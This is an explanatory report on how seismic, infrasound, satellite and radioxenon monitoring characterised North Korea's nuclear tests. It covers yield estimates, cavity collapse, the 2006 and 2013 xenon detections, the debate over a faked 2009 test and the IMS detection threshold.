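The IDC's software detected the sixth test using data from 36 seismic stations and gave it a magnitude of 5.8, which analysts later raised to 6.1. Two hydroacoustic stations and one infrasound station also recorded signals. The USGS first reported a magnitude of 5.2 and then 6.3, according to 38 North's *Sixth Nuclear Test Detected at Punggye-ri, Declared to be a Hydrogen Bomb* (2017).

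The clearest signals at the Ussuriysk infrasound station arrived about 24 and 25 minutes after the explosion. Gaebler and colleagues calculated that the first had travelled through the stratosphere and the second had climbed above 100 km. They describe this as the first time that sound from an underground nuclear test had travelled so high and still been strong enough for a distant IMS station to record clearly. Sound that strong suggests that the surface of the mountain moved violently.

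The depth estimate used recordings from four arrays in North America. Simulated waves from explosions at depths of 0 to 1,500 metres, in steps of 100 metres, fitted the recordings best between 400 and 800 metres. This range agrees with the limit from the terrain. The moment tensor was only 60 per cent outward push, partly because the mountain's slopes turn some of the energy into S waves.

A second event followed eight and a half minutes later at almost the same place. The CTBTO soon ruled out another explosion, and in April 2018 it reported growing evidence that the cavity had collapsed. Gaebler and colleagues found that 65 per cent of the movement was inward. Walter and colleagues used a different method, a comparison of S-waves, which also points to a collapse.

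Aftershocks of the fifth and sixth tests continued for years. Kitov and colleagues had counted almost ninety by late 2021, including more than a dozen from the first nine months of that year. They describe such a long sequence as exceptional for explosions of this size. They attribute it to broken rock still collapsing above the two neighbouring cavities and to the two damaged zones affecting each other. The first aftershock came on 11 September 2016, two days after the fifth test. The automatic software missed it, but template matching, using the January 2016 test as the template, found it and analysts confirmed it.

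Kitov and colleagues then used the aftershocks as templates to search older data. They found three larger events on 25 May 2014, 467 days after the third test, and two in 2016 before the fifth test. The waveforms of these events match those of the later aftershocks, which resemble earthquakes, so collapses in the old cavities are a better explanation than small secret tests. The evidence is limited, because only two IMS arrays were close enough to detect events this small, one fewer than the IDC requires, and many of the signals are too weak for an analyst to check by eye.

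Satellites recorded the damage at the surface. A radar satellite sends pulses to the ground and measures the phase of the returning waves, which changes when the distance to the ground changes. Analysts can detect movements of a few millimetres by comparing two passes, but only toward or away from the satellite. Gaebler and colleagues compared images from 29 August and 12 September 2017 and found that the ground had moved over an area of about 3 by 4 km, by up to 10 cm where they could measure it. In the centre, the surface had changed too much to match the two images, so this result omits the largest movements. Optical images also showed landslides.

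### Why the yield estimates still differ

Gaebler and colleagues estimated the yield of the 2017 test at about 400 kilotons. They started with a magnitude of 6.2, based on 15 stations that had recorded all six tests, and converted it to a yield using a formula from Novaya Zemlya, a former Soviet test site in the Arctic. They warn that the estimate may be too high, because the shape of the mountain focused the waves and probably raised the magnitude by about 0.1. If the formula has the usual slope of 0.75, subtracting 0.1 from the magnitude lowers the yield to about 300 kilotons.

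Chaves, Lay and Voytan (2018), in *Yield estimate (230 kt) for a Mueller-Murphy model*, estimated a yield of 230 ± 50 kilotons, assuming a depth of 750 metres and a large zone of damaged rock that slowed the echo from the surface. The later study by Voytan and colleagues gives 230 kilotons from one method and 250 from another. These results agree closely, but the same three researchers worked on both papers and used the same model of the explosion, so an error in the model would affect every estimate.

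The assumed rock type affects the yield estimate even more. For the IDC's magnitude of 6.07, the Semipalatinsk formula gives about 145 kilotons and the Nevada formula about 450. Nobody outside North Korea has independently measured the yield of any test at Punggye-ri, so seismologists cannot determine which formula fits the site. Voytan and colleagues' formula for Punggye-ri does not solve this problem, because it is based on their own yield estimates.

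Their method also depends on how much of the wave's energy the Earth absorbs along the way. The amplitude at frequency f falls by a factor of e^(−πft*), where t* is the travel time divided by a measure of how well the rock transmits waves. They estimate an average t* of 0.78 ± 0.03 seconds. At 4 Hz, a change of 0.03 seconds changes the predicted amplitude by almost half, and t* may vary by 0.4 seconds from one path to another. They could use a single average only because more than 500 stations recorded the 2017 test.

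Comparisons between tests are more reliable if analysts use the same stations for each test. When Voytan and colleagues averaged all the available recordings, the 2017 signal was only 9.3 times as strong at high frequencies as the 2006 signal. But all their measurements for 2006 came from one array in Australia, where signals from North Korea are unusually strong. After they corrected for this, the ratio rose to 35. Analysts can therefore be much more certain that the sixth test was far larger than the others than they can be that it released 250 kilotons rather than 150 or 400.

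### Did North Korea test a hydrogen bomb?

A hydrogen bomb has its fusion fuel in a separate stage and usually releases hundreds of kilotons or more. North Korea said it tested one in January 2016, but the explosion was no larger than the 2013 test, and published estimates of its yield reach only about 24 kilotons. It is therefore very unlikely that the test was a successful full-scale hydrogen bomb. The seismic data cannot rule out a device whose fusion stage failed, or a fission bomb with a little fusion fuel to increase its yield.

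In September 2017 North Korea again claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb. This time the yield was large enough to fit the claim but did not prove it, because fission alone can also release that much energy. In 1952 the United States tested Ivy King, a pure fission bomb with a yield of about 500 kilotons. Such a bomb needs a lot of uranium or plutonium, so a jump from about 20 kilotons to more than 200 within a year would be easier to explain if fusion played a part. The seismic recordings provide only the yield for that argument, which also depends on what is known about weapon design and North Korea's stocks of material.

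Seismic waves carry almost no information about how a bomb works. The nuclear reactions finish in about a microsecond, while each cycle of the waves that reach distant stations lasts from a fraction of a second to many seconds. By the time the hot gas starts pushing on the surrounding rock, it makes little difference whether fission or fusion heated it. When reporters asked about North Korea's 2017 claim, Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, declined to guess whether the device was a hydrogen bomb, according to Reuters' *CTBTO says North Korea nuclear test 'much larger' than previous events* (2017).

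## Can an explosion be called nuclear when no radioactivity is found?

Only fission products prove directly that an explosion was nuclear, but after most of North Korea's tests the IMS detected little or no radioactivity that analysts could attribute to them. The hardest case is the May 2009 test. Several sensitive xenon stations were operating in the region, and none detected any xenon from it.

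### How rock holds the gas in

The hot gas from an underground nuclear explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward to form a cavity. When the pressure drops, the rock springs back and presses inward. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a report for the US Congress, calls this ring of squeezed rock a "containment cage". As long as the cage presses harder than the gas, it closes existing cracks and stops new ones from opening. Some rock melted by the explosion also seals cracks as it turns to glass.

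The cage of compressed rock that traps radioactive gas underground may be weaker around a small explosion than a large one. *CTBT Evasion Scenarios* (Hafemeister, 2009) reports that the last four American tests that vented all had yields below 20 kilotons.

Burying a device deeper helps contain its radioactivity. At the Nevada test site, engineers generally buried a device at a depth of at least 120 metres times the cube root of its yield in kilotons, and never less than about 180 metres. For the yields that Jack Murphy and colleagues estimated for North Korea's first two tests, this rule requires depths of 180 and about 200 metres. If their depth estimates of 200 and 550 metres are right, the first test barely met the American standard, and the second was almost three times as deep as required.

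The type of rock also matters, because heat turns water in the rock into steam and releases carbon dioxide from carbonates such as limestone, and both gases raise the pressure in the cavity. Natural fractures may already lead to the surface. Gas can also escape through the tunnel or shaft, so engineers fill it with material such as sand, gravel and concrete. Some tests also need an open pipe from the device to the instruments. *The Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Adushkin, 2001) shows part of one, about two metres wide, from a Soviet tunnel test in 1989.

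If high-pressure gas has an open path, it vents within minutes or hours and may carry particles with it. Gas can also seep through small cracks for weeks or months, and then almost only noble gases and some iodine escape. Even after the pressure in the cavity has equalized, falling air pressure can draw gas out in steps. Gas rises through the cracks, and some of it soaks into their porous walls. When air pressure rises again, it pushes the gas in the cracks back down, but the gas in the walls stays where it is and starts from there when the pressure next falls.

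The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s 2009 Nuclear Test* (2010) judged that gas escaping more than a few weeks after a test would probably be too weak to detect hundreds of miles away. That was too pessimistic, since xenon reached Japan almost eight weeks after the 2013 test.

### Leaks from American and Soviet tests

Before August 1963, the United States had no specific design rules for containing underground tests. It adopted some after signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and tightened them after a 10-kiloton test called Baneberry vented a large radioactive cloud in December 1970. The US Department of Energy counted accidental releases from 101 of 335 tests (30 per cent) between August 1963 and the end of 1970, but from only 6 of the 388 tests that followed (less than 2 per cent).

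Other counts are higher because they include slow seepage and deliberate releases, such as those from drilling into a cavity for samples. The Office of Technology Assessment included these and counted 126 tests after 1970 that released radioactivity. Together they released about 54,000 curies (2 × 10¹⁵ becquerels), about a fifth of it from containment failures and late seepage. The total is well below the xenon-133 activity that a single one-kiloton explosion produces.

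Soviet tests leaked more often. According to Hafemeister, 90 per cent of tests at the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya leaked, as did 40 per cent of all Soviet underground tests. A National Academy of Sciences report quoted by the Congressional Research Service says that all the tests at Novaya Zemlya and about half of those at Semipalatinsk leaked. The rock at Novaya Zemlya contained more water and carbonate, which probably explains much of the difference between the sites.

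Many of these leaks were so small that only instruments at the test site could measure them. The percentages therefore overstate how often a station in another country would have detected a leak.

### Xenon after the 2006 test

North Korea's first test leaked radioactive material, which three sets of measurements detected. The US government said that air samples collected on 11 October 2006, two days after the explosion, contained radioactive debris. It would not say whether the debris was particles, gas or both.

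That night a Swedish team set up a mobile xenon sampler near South Korea's northern border. They took five samples over the next few days and flew them to Stockholm. *Measurements of radioxenon in ground level air in South Korea* (Ringbom, Elmgren and colleagues, 2009) reports xenon-133 in four of them, at 1.5, 7.2, 2.0 and 1.6 millibecquerels per cubic metre. To find the normal level there, the team installed a permanent system and took 82 more samples that winter. These averaged 0.24 and never exceeded 0.9, so the highest October reading was about eight times the highest background one.

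The wind had been blowing from the direction of the test site, and there were very few other possible sources to the north. Ringbom and colleagues worked backwards from the highest reading to estimate a release of 7 × 10¹³ becquerels, or 0.7 per cent of the xenon-133 from a one-kiloton explosion. They call the uncertainty large. Two samples also contained hints of xenon-133m, which would point to fresh fission, but the amounts were barely above the detection limit. The case therefore depends mainly on the height of the xenon-133 peak, its timing and the wind.

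Only ten of the planned 40 IMS noble gas systems had been installed by then, none of them close to North Korea. CTBTO modellers calculated that gas from the test would reach Yellowknife in northern Canada, about 7,000 km away, on 22 October, with peaks on the 23rd and 27th. The station recorded raised levels of xenon-133 on the 21st and 25th and somewhat lower levels in between. The two peaks matched the forecast but came about two days early. They did not show when the gas had escaped, because the model produced the same pattern for releases up to two days after the explosion.

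The most obvious other possible source of the xenon was the isotope plant at Chalk River. Canadian scientists had records of the plant's emissions and concluded fairly confidently that the xenon on several of those days came from the test. Yellowknife detected no other xenon isotope, so nobody could use isotope ratios to check this conclusion. Particle stations in Japan and Alaska found nothing, even after laboratories measured their filters again. The Yellowknife detection alone would be fairly good evidence of a nuclear test. The South Korean samples make the case much stronger because the team collected them closer to the site and within days of the test, and they contained several times the normal level of xenon.

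### Nothing in 2009

By May 2009 the IMS had noble gas stations operating continuously at Ussuriysk in Russia, Takasaki in Japan and Guangzhou in China. Each could detect 0.2 millibecquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre or less. *The announced nuclear test in the DPRK on 25 May 2009* (Pearce, Becker and colleagues, 2009) simulated an immediate release of gas from a four-kiloton nuclear explosion. The wind would have carried the gas to the stations, which should have detected it even if only 0.1 per cent had escaped. The paper concluded that the rock had held in more than 99.9 per cent of any xenon.

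They also checked for later seepage. The network could have detected a release of 10¹⁴ becquerels from the site on every day of the following three weeks, and a release of 10¹³ becquerels or less on all but three of those days.

A tenth of a per cent of the xenon-133 from four kilotons is 4 × 10¹³ becquerels, more than half of what Ringbom and colleagues estimated for 2006, so the figure of 99.9 per cent is less remarkable than it sounds. The simulation shows only that the second test did not release more than that at once, and it may have released far less.

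No government reported finding any radioactivity either. South Korea was sampling air north of Seoul, and in early June a military source told The Korea Times (2009) that confirming the test would take more time. In 2006 the US director of national intelligence had said that the debris "confirms" a nuclear explosion, but in 2009 the director said that North Korea had "probably" conducted one.

### Disputed xenon in 2016 and 2017

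After the test of January 2016, 28 IMS noble gas systems were running for at least part of the next two months, according to Auer, Gheddou and colleagues. Six weeks after the explosion, five consecutive 12-hour samples at Takasaki contained raised levels of xenon-133. Slides from a CTBTO conference list them as 1.76, 1.79, 1.44, 1.30 and 0.67 millibecquerels per cubic metre. The median there in 2015 was 0.15, but levels also rose above 1 on six occasions that year, when there was no test.

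In *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test*, De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2017) ran a transport model backwards with 51 slightly different versions of the weather. A release of about 7 × 10¹² becquerels of xenon-133 from Punggye-ri fitted the measurements. That is about 1.3 per cent of what would remain 41 days after a ten-kiloton explosion. Low air pressure at the site at the time could have drawn the gas out. The station detected no xenon-131m, but the model predicted too little of it to detect, so this does not count against a test.

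De Meutter and colleagues found that no single civil source could explain the readings, but this result depends on the release limits they assumed. They allowed civil plants to release at most 10¹² becquerels a day, which they considered a reasonable maximum for Europe and Asia, but allowed the test site ten times as much. With the higher limit, a civil source in a long band through China and into Russia could also explain the readings, and they ruled this out only because they knew of no plant there that was large enough. They also could not exclude a source close to Takasaki, though they thought five high samples in a row made that unlikely. North Korea is a plausible source of this xenon, but the evidence is much weaker than it was in 2006.

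The evidence for the last two tests is weaker still. CTBTO scientists examined episodes of raised xenon levels after both, but such episodes also occur when nobody has tested. In September 2017 South Korea's nuclear safety commission announced that it had found traces of xenon-133 and attributed them to North Korea, but said it could not tell what kind of device had exploded. Such findings are hard to settle (Goodwin, Britton and Davies, 2020), partly because much of the civil background consists of a single isotope near the detection limit, which leaves analysts no ratio to compare.

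### Could North Korea have faked the 2009 test?

Because no xenon was found, some experts asked whether North Korea had set off a huge pile of ordinary explosives. Some people had suggested the same about the October 2006 explosion, which seemed too small for a nuclear test, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *North Korea’s Bomb*.

In Arms Control Wonk's *DPRK* (2009), Geoffrey Forden, a scientist at MIT, worked out how North Korea could fake a nuclear test with TNT. He assumed 2,500 tons of it, which would fit in a chamber 12 metres on a side. Four ten-ton trucks a night, with a fifth every tenth night, could deliver it in two months, possibly without satellites detecting them. North Korea could then claim to have used up about 6 kg of plutonium and secretly keep it. Forden doubted that one bomb's worth of plutonium was worth the risk of discovery, but he thought the scenario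 was plausible enough for inspectors to insist on drilling into the cavity one day.

Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, disagreed, writing in The Hill that the explosion was too large to be chemical and "must have been nuclear". He was more cautious at a conference that June, where he called a bluff technically possible but highly implausible, according to the CTBTO's *Experts sure about nature of the DPRK event*. There are four main arguments against a fake, and some are stronger than others.

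Forden's 2,500 tons of explosive is toward the low end of the published yields. For 4.6 kilotons, his trucks would need almost four months and the chamber would have to be about 14 metres on a side. That makes the job harder, but a determined government could still do it.

In summarising Richards's argument, the CTBTO stresses that several thousand tons of explosives would have had to explode instantaneously. This is a serious objection if the explosives were spread through several tunnels, since mining blasts with many separate charges produce much weaker signals, but a weak one if they were in a single chamber. A detonation travels through TNT at nearly 7 km per second and would cross 14 metres in about two milliseconds, far too quickly for a distant seismometer to register the delay. American scientists had also fired more than a thousand tons of blasting agent in one underground chamber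 in Nevada in 1993.

Richards said that preparations for such an operation would have been detected. This is a better argument, because trucks would have had to deliver hundreds of loads of explosives while governments were watching the site. The rock from the chamber would have been less conspicuous, because digging a kilometre of tunnel three metres wide and high already produces 9,000 cubic metres of rock, several times the volume of the chamber. But nobody has published a search of satellite images thorough enough to rule out deliveries at night.

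The IDC's estimated locations for this test and the 2006 test are less than 3 km apart, and the seismic signals look very similar. A chemical explosion in the same rock would also have produced similar signals, so the similarity does little to show that the explosion was nuclear. North Korea's history and motives are more important evidence. It had already exploded a nuclear device there, and it had a strong reason to test an improved one and little reason to fake a nuclear test.

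The later tests strengthen that last argument. Forden's trucks would have needed nearly ten years to deliver enough explosive to match even the low estimate for the 2017 test, 145 kilotons. None of the four tests after 2009 produced a clear xenon signal within days, so the lack of one in 2009 no longer looks unusual for this site. A nuclear test that leaked very little is by far the best explanation, whether by design or by luck. This is still an inference, and in 2010 the Congressional Research Service described the question as unresolved.

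### An explosion, a nuclear explosion, and a culprit

Analysts can establish that an event was an explosion without detecting any radioactivity. In 2009 they could do so from the seismic signals alone. The infrasound was only as strong as that from about three tons of TNT exploding at the surface, but the seismic waves indicated several kilotons, so the explosion must have been underground.

When no fission products are found in the air or at the site, the best evidence that an explosion was nuclear is its size. An explosion of 145 kilotons is too large to be plausibly chemical. At a few kilotons, the conclusion also depends on the history of the site, the state's announcement and whatever intelligence agencies know. At a few hundred tons, size is little help, because mines set off blasts that large. Governments may act without proof. On 12 June 2009, the UN Security Council condemned North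 Korea's nuclear test and tightened sanctions, although nobody had reported any radioactive xenon from it.

Identifying the state responsible is often easier than proving the explosion was nuclear. The IDC's error ellipse for the May 2009 explosion lay inside North Korea, whose government controls the site and claimed the test. An explosion in the open ocean would be much harder to attribute, because its location would not point to any one state.

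A test's location also does not show who built the device. Britain carried out 24 tests in Nevada with the United States. The Congressional Research Service considered whether Iran might one day test in North Korea, though it found no sign that it had. Particles of unburned uranium or plutonium could help identify a bomb's maker, but if the rock traps them, other governments have to rely on intelligence.

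## What did the xenon measured in April 2013 establish?

In April 2013, almost eight weeks after North Korea's third test, two IMS stations detected xenon-131m and xenon-133 in the same air samples. In 2006, only xenon-133 had been detected at Yellowknife. With both isotopes, analysts could estimate when the gas had formed by comparing their amounts.

### Weeks without a finding

The test took place on 12 February. Three days later, the CTBTO (2013) cautioned that any radioactivity might take several weeks to reach a station. *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea* reports that the Japan Atomic Energy Agency checked data from IMS stations in Japan and around North Korea for three weeks and found nothing significant. On 12 March, the CTBTO said it had still not detected any noble gases it could attribute to the test. Its spokeswoman, Annika Thunborg, said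 it was "very unlikely that we will register anything at this point", according to The Jerusalem Post's *No smoking gun from last month's North Korea nuclear test*. By then, decay had left only about 2.5 per cent of the explosion's xenon-133, including the gas still underground.

In April, the station at Takasaki, Japan, about 1,000 km from the test site, collected three unusual samples in a row. A few days later, the station at Ussuriysk, Russia, collected two more with lower xenon concentrations. The CTBTO (2013) announced the detections on 23 April.

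Published dates for the samples differ slightly, mostly because of time zones. Kurzeja, Buckley and colleagues (2017) list the start time of each 12-hour sample in *Detection of nuclear testing from surface concentration measurements*. The Takasaki samples ran from 19:00 UTC on 7 April to 07:00 UTC on 9 April. That was 04:00 on 8 April to 16:00 on 9 April in Japan, consistent with JAEA's dates of 8 and 9 April. Scientific papers often give 7–8 April, the UTC dates on which the samples began. Sampling at Ussuriysk ran from noon UTC on 12 April to noon UTC on 13 April.

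### Dating the gas

If no new xenon forms, the fraction of an isotope left after t days is 2^(−t/T), where T is its half-life in days. For 55 days, this gives:

| Isotope | Half-life | Half-lives in 55 days | Fraction left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-131m | 11.84 days | 4.6 | 4% |
| Xenon-133 | 5.25 days | 10.5 | 0.07% |
| Xenon-133m | 2.20 days | 25 | 0.000003% |
| Xenon-135 | 9.14 hours | 144 | none |

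Not one atom of xenon-135 from a ten-kiloton explosion would survive that long, and the xenon-133m would be far too weak to measure. That leaves xenon-131m and xenon-133. Because xenon-133 decays faster, the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 rises about 57-fold in 55 days, doubling every 9.4 days. If R₀ is the ratio at the start and R the ratio in the sample, the time that has passed is

t = 9.4 × log₂(R / R₀) days

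This formula does not work from the moment of the explosion, because almost no xenon-131m exists then and R₀ is close to zero. Most of it forms later, as iodine-131 decays with a half-life of about eight days. If the iodine and the xenon stay together in a sealed cavity, the amount of xenon-131m at time t is proportional to

e^(−λₓt) − e^(−λᵢt)

where λₓ and λᵢ are ln 2 divided by the half-lives of xenon-131m and iodine-131. The amount grows for about two weeks and then falls. Xenon-133 also forms from iodine, but within a few days.

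Between day 5 and day 55, xenon decay alone would raise the ratio about 39-fold, but with the iodine included it rises about 230-fold. An analyst who knew the ratio on day 5 and ignored the iodine would conclude from the day 55 ratio that 74 days had passed instead of 50.

The CTBTO announced in April 2013 that the ratio was consistent with fission "more than 50 days" before the detection, and that this coincided "very well" with the test. But a later calculation by Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at the CTBTO, underestimated the age of the gas in one of the Japanese samples by seven to nine days, depending on the bomb material. That is about three times the stated uncertainty or more. The sample contained only about half as much xenon-131m, relative to xenon-133, as the calculation predicts for its real age.

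One possible reason is that the xenon had separated from the iodine that decays into it. Once separated, the gas stops gaining xenon-131m and looks younger than it is. The ratio can therefore give an age of six to eight weeks, but not an exact date.

A matching age is also weaker evidence of a bomb than it may seem, because gas from an isotope plant can have the same ratio of these two isotopes, and gas that had aged for several weeks inside reactor fuel could have a similar one.

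### The case for North Korea

In *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues (2014) make the fullest case for linking the xenon to the test. They found that the samples were unique in the measurement history of the two stations, both of which had been operating since at least 2009. The isotope ratios were consistent with the test, and transport modelling showed that the air could have come from Punggye-ri. They concluded that the xenon was "likely" from the test. At a conference the year before, Ringbom (2013) had said "very likely" in *Connection Between Radioxenon Samples Collected in the IMS in April 2013*.

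According to *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test*, a reanalysis discussed below, the attribution relied mainly on how unusual the samples were. This is reasonable, since an isotope plant or reactor in regular operation should have produced similar samples before. But it does less to rule out a rare event at a civil facility, such as an accidental release of old gas.

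Ringbom and colleagues also found that a single release could not explain all five samples. Kurzeja and colleagues report that the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 was about eight times as high at Ussuriysk as at Takasaki, with an estimated measurement error of at most 50 per cent. The samples were taken about five days apart, and decay would raise the ratio by less than half in that time. An eightfold rise would take almost a month. The two stations must therefore have sampled gas with different histories, even if all of it came from the same explosion.

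Ringbom and colleagues calculated that each release contained about 0.7 terabecquerels of xenon-131m. They estimated that this was 1 to 10 per cent of the xenon-131m inventory of a ten-kiloton explosion, depending on how the isotopes had separated underground and how the gas escaped. The full inventory would then be 7 to 70 terabecquerels. The percentages assume a yield of ten kilotons, so they cannot be used to measure the yield independently.

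### Why did the gas come out so late?

The CTBTO said in its announcement that the gas could have seeped through the rock, or that people working at the site could have released it. *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions* (Carrigan, Sun and colleagues, 2016) is the most detailed attempt to choose between these explanations.

The researchers began with an experiment at the site of a 1989 nuclear test in Nevada, 600 metres underground. The roof of the cavity had collapsed, leaving a column of rubble, called a chimney, that reached within 200 metres of the surface. For ten days they pumped in air mixed with a harmless tracer gas, which raised the pressure in the chimney by about 40 millibars. They estimated from models that this was only 10 to 20 per cent of the push that the heat of a real explosion would provide. The tracer still reached the surface in about two days. According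 to the models, it would have taken months if only changes in the weather had drawn it up.

If gas rose as easily through Mount Mantap as at the Nevada site, some should have come out within days of the test. The comparison is rough, because the Nevada site is volcanic rock with deep vertical cracks and Mount Mantap is mainly granite or diorite. But it shows that a seven-week delay needs an explanation, such as unusually tight rock or a sealed tunnel that somebody later opened.

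Carrigan and colleagues then simulated how the mix of xenon isotopes would change in different places underground. In the chimney, heat drives out much of the early gas, including xenon-133, while the iodine stays behind and continues to produce xenon-131m. The remaining gas therefore becomes rich in xenon-131m. In a tunnel or other empty space nearer the surface, the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 is lower. The Ussuriysk samples matched the simulated chimney gas, and the Takasaki samples matched the simulated tunnel gas.

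This suggests that workers opened an access tunnel, releasing the gas that reached Takasaki, and a few days later drilled into the cavity, releasing the gas that reached Ussuriysk. Testing countries commonly drill into the cavity to collect samples. Ringbom and colleagues had already suggested that the gas in the Ussuriysk samples came from deeper inside the site.

This explains the eightfold difference well, but the model has many adjustable features. Simulations of a test of 5 to 8 kilotons in granite fitted both Russian samples best, but all yields from 1 to 10 kilotons fit within the measurement error. Most published seismic estimates for the test are above 8 kilotons, so the simulations and the seismology appear to agree only loosely. North Korea has not said whether it opened a tunnel or drilled in April 2013.

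Kurzeja and colleagues favour a different explanation. They simulated a constant release from Punggye-ri, and the simulated gas reached Ussuriysk seven times in April. Four of those times coincided with raised xenon-133 there, including 3 April and 5–6 April, before the detections at Takasaki. They concluded that gas had escaped continuously during April and that Ussuriysk detected it only when the wind carried it there. That would fit slow seepage, perhaps with falling air pressure drawing out more gas at times. However, xenon-133 was not raised when two of the plumes were predicted to arrive, on 17 and 22 April, and xenon-131m was raised only on 12–13 and 23 April. A constant release also does not explain the different ratios at the two stations, unless gas was escaping from different depths.

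A tunnel opening followed by drilling better explains the xenon ratios. Satellite images of fresh work at a tunnel entrance in early April would considerably strengthen this explanation.

### Searching for the source again

Later modellers tested whether they could find the source from the xenon without assuming it was Punggye-ri. *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* searched the map cell by cell for the releases that best fitted 57 samples from 5 to 15 April, and repeated the search with 51 versions of the weather.

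Using xenon-133 measurements, the modellers found two likely source regions, one around the test site and the other near the border between China and Mongolia. The border region fitted better when they gave weak readings a lot of weight, but the test site did when the strongest readings dominated. The result favouring the test site is more convincing because a larger share of the xenon in weak readings comes from civil sources. The border region also became less likely when the modellers set most of the weak readings to zero.

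A second search, using xenon-131m, identified the test site as the single most likely region. This check is not fully independent, because the weather, stations and sampling times were the same, but the civil background of xenon-133 affects it less.

By assuming the gas came from Punggye-ri, the modellers could also estimate when it escaped. The clearest release was on 6–7 April, though it may have started on the 4th. A simulation by Kurzeja and colleagues gave a similar result, with air taking about two days to travel from the test site to Takasaki. Air reached Ussuriysk in little more than half a day, so the gas detected there on 12–13 April probably left the site several days after the gas detected in Japan.

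Kurzeja and colleagues also estimated the probability that the rise in xenon at Ussuriysk on 12–13 April came from Punggye-ri. They compared the plume predicted for those days with other rises in xenon around that date. The probability was 44 per cent using xenon-133 alone, 58 per cent using xenon-131m alone, and 96 per cent using both. When they ignored the strength of the signal and used only its shape, the combined figure fell to 72 per cent.

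The gain from using two isotopes is plausible, but 96 per cent is not the probability that North Korea was the source. The calculation gave every possible source the same prior weight, treated a measure of fit as a probability, and standardised the result to seven days. Kurzeja and colleagues had also read the measurements off a scanned graph from the 2014 paper. The figures are more useful for comparing the isotopes than for judging whether North Korea was the source.

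Three other reanalyses listed in *Source localisation* also identified the test site as a likely source. All these studies used much the same xenon data, so their agreement shows that the result does not depend on one modelling method, but it cannot rule out another source that would produce the same readings.

### Reactors, isotope plants and deception

On the day of the announcement, CTBTO radionuclide expert Mika Nikkinen said that his team was still ruling out other possible sources. He said a reactor could have released the gas "under certain specific conditions", but he had no information about such a release. The CTBTO ruled out the damaged Fukushima plant, according to Nextgov's *Possible North Korea Nuke Test Emissions Identified* (2013). Its reactors had shut down two years earlier, so the xenon-133 from their operation had already decayed.

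The region had several other possible sources of the xenon. Kurzeja and colleagues list four nuclear power sites in South Korea, the Ohi plant in Japan and a facility near Tokyo that produced medical isotopes. Ringbom and colleagues also considered northern China, but thought it unlikely because they knew of no xenon source there. That argument depends on a complete list of sources, and some local ones may be missing, according to the study that found the second region near Mongolia.

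Even for known facilities, estimates are rough. *Setting the baseline for estimated background observations at IMS* compared expected civil emissions with measurements for the whole of 2014. At most stations, the predicted xenon-133 was of the right order of magnitude. That is accurate enough to show that a station's usual readings come from civil sources, but not to subtract the civil xenon precisely from a particular sample. Chimney emission records from nearby facilities for early April 2013 would have been a better test.

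North Korea could also have released xenon deliberately to make a chemical explosion look nuclear. The CTBTO acknowledged that releasing the gas without a nuclear explosion was feasible, but it considered producing the seismic signal with ordinary explosives "technically very challenging" and hard to hide. The strongest argument against a fake was therefore the seismic evidence rather than the xenon.

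### What the xenon adds to the seismic evidence

Without a seismic event, the five samples would have been much harder to interpret. Analysts would have known that the gas came from fission, probably six to eight weeks earlier, and that its source might have been in North Korea or somewhere near Mongolia. An unreported civil release would have been a natural first guess. Kurzeja and colleagues point out that xenon analysts need notice of a possible test to know which period to examine.

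The seismic stations gave the exact time of the explosion and placed it inside an established test site. One of the reanalyses limited the possible xenon sources to places where seismometers had recorded activity. Unusual xenon of about the right age and from about the right direction is hard to explain as a coincidence when there had been a strong explosion on 12 February. The xenon makes a nuclear test considerably more certain than the seismic signal and North Korea's announcement did by themselves. The remaining doubt is whether the xenon came from a civil source that nobody has identified.

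Ringbom and colleagues could learn nothing from the xenon ratios about the bomb material, which was what governments most wanted to know about. Nextgov reported that North Korea's first two devices had used plutonium and that experts wanted to know whether the third had used highly enriched uranium, which would have meant a second way of making bombs. According to a CTBTO fact sheet, telling the two materials apart requires early detection and plenty of radioactivity, and the April samples met neither condition.

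Supporters of the treaty drew a broader conclusion. Jon Wolfsthal of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, wrote that the network's performance "all but put[s] to rest" concerns about detecting underground tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *IMS Detects Radioactive Gases From N. Korean Nuclear Test* (2013). His claim was fair for the seismic network and explosions of this size. The xenon supports it much less, because the CTBTO had stopped expecting to detect any and admitted in April that such a late detection was "indeed unusual". If workers released the gas by opening a tunnel, the detection depended on North Korea's decision to open it. Had they waited another month, less than 2 per cent of that xenon-133 would have been left.

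## How small an explosion can the network identify, and how could one be hidden?

The smallest of North Korea's six declared tests probably had a yield equivalent to at least 500 tons of TNT, and all six took place at a site that other governments were watching. A state that wanted to test in secret would choose a smaller explosion, try to weaken its signal, or both.

### Detecting, locating and identifying

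One station can detect an event, but analysts need several to locate it. Identifying the cause usually takes a larger event, because the tests that separate explosions from earthquakes need clear signals. The treaty leaves identification to member states, as the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains.

The CTBTO has used "detect" and "identify" loosely. On 6 February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) described the IMS as capable of "detecting" nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more. Eleven days later, it described the IMS as capable of "identifying events consistent with nuclear test explosions" of that size. The second wording is better, because the later statement also reported that the stations had detected two far smaller events in western China in June 2020. According to the Arms Control Association, Floyd said that nobody could assess the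 cause of those events with confidence from this data alone.

The network was designed to detect explosions of 1,000 tons. Floyd told Kommersant that the threshold is now half that and that he expects it to fall further, but he said the network will never register explosions close to zero because it wasn't designed to. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quotes him as "way less confident" below 500 tons. An explosion of 500 tons has a magnitude of about mb 4.2 under the Semipalatinsk relation but only 3.7 under the Nevada one. For the 500-ton threshold to hold everywhere, the network must detect events half a magnitude unit smaller in places where the rock absorbs more of the waves.

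### How seismologists map the threshold

To map a detection threshold, seismologists divide the globe into a grid. For each point, they calculate how strong the P waves from an event of a given magnitude would be at each station and how often they would exceed the station's usual noise. This gives the probability that at least three stations detect the event. They then lower the magnitude until the probability falls to a chosen level, usually 90 per cent, and map that magnitude.

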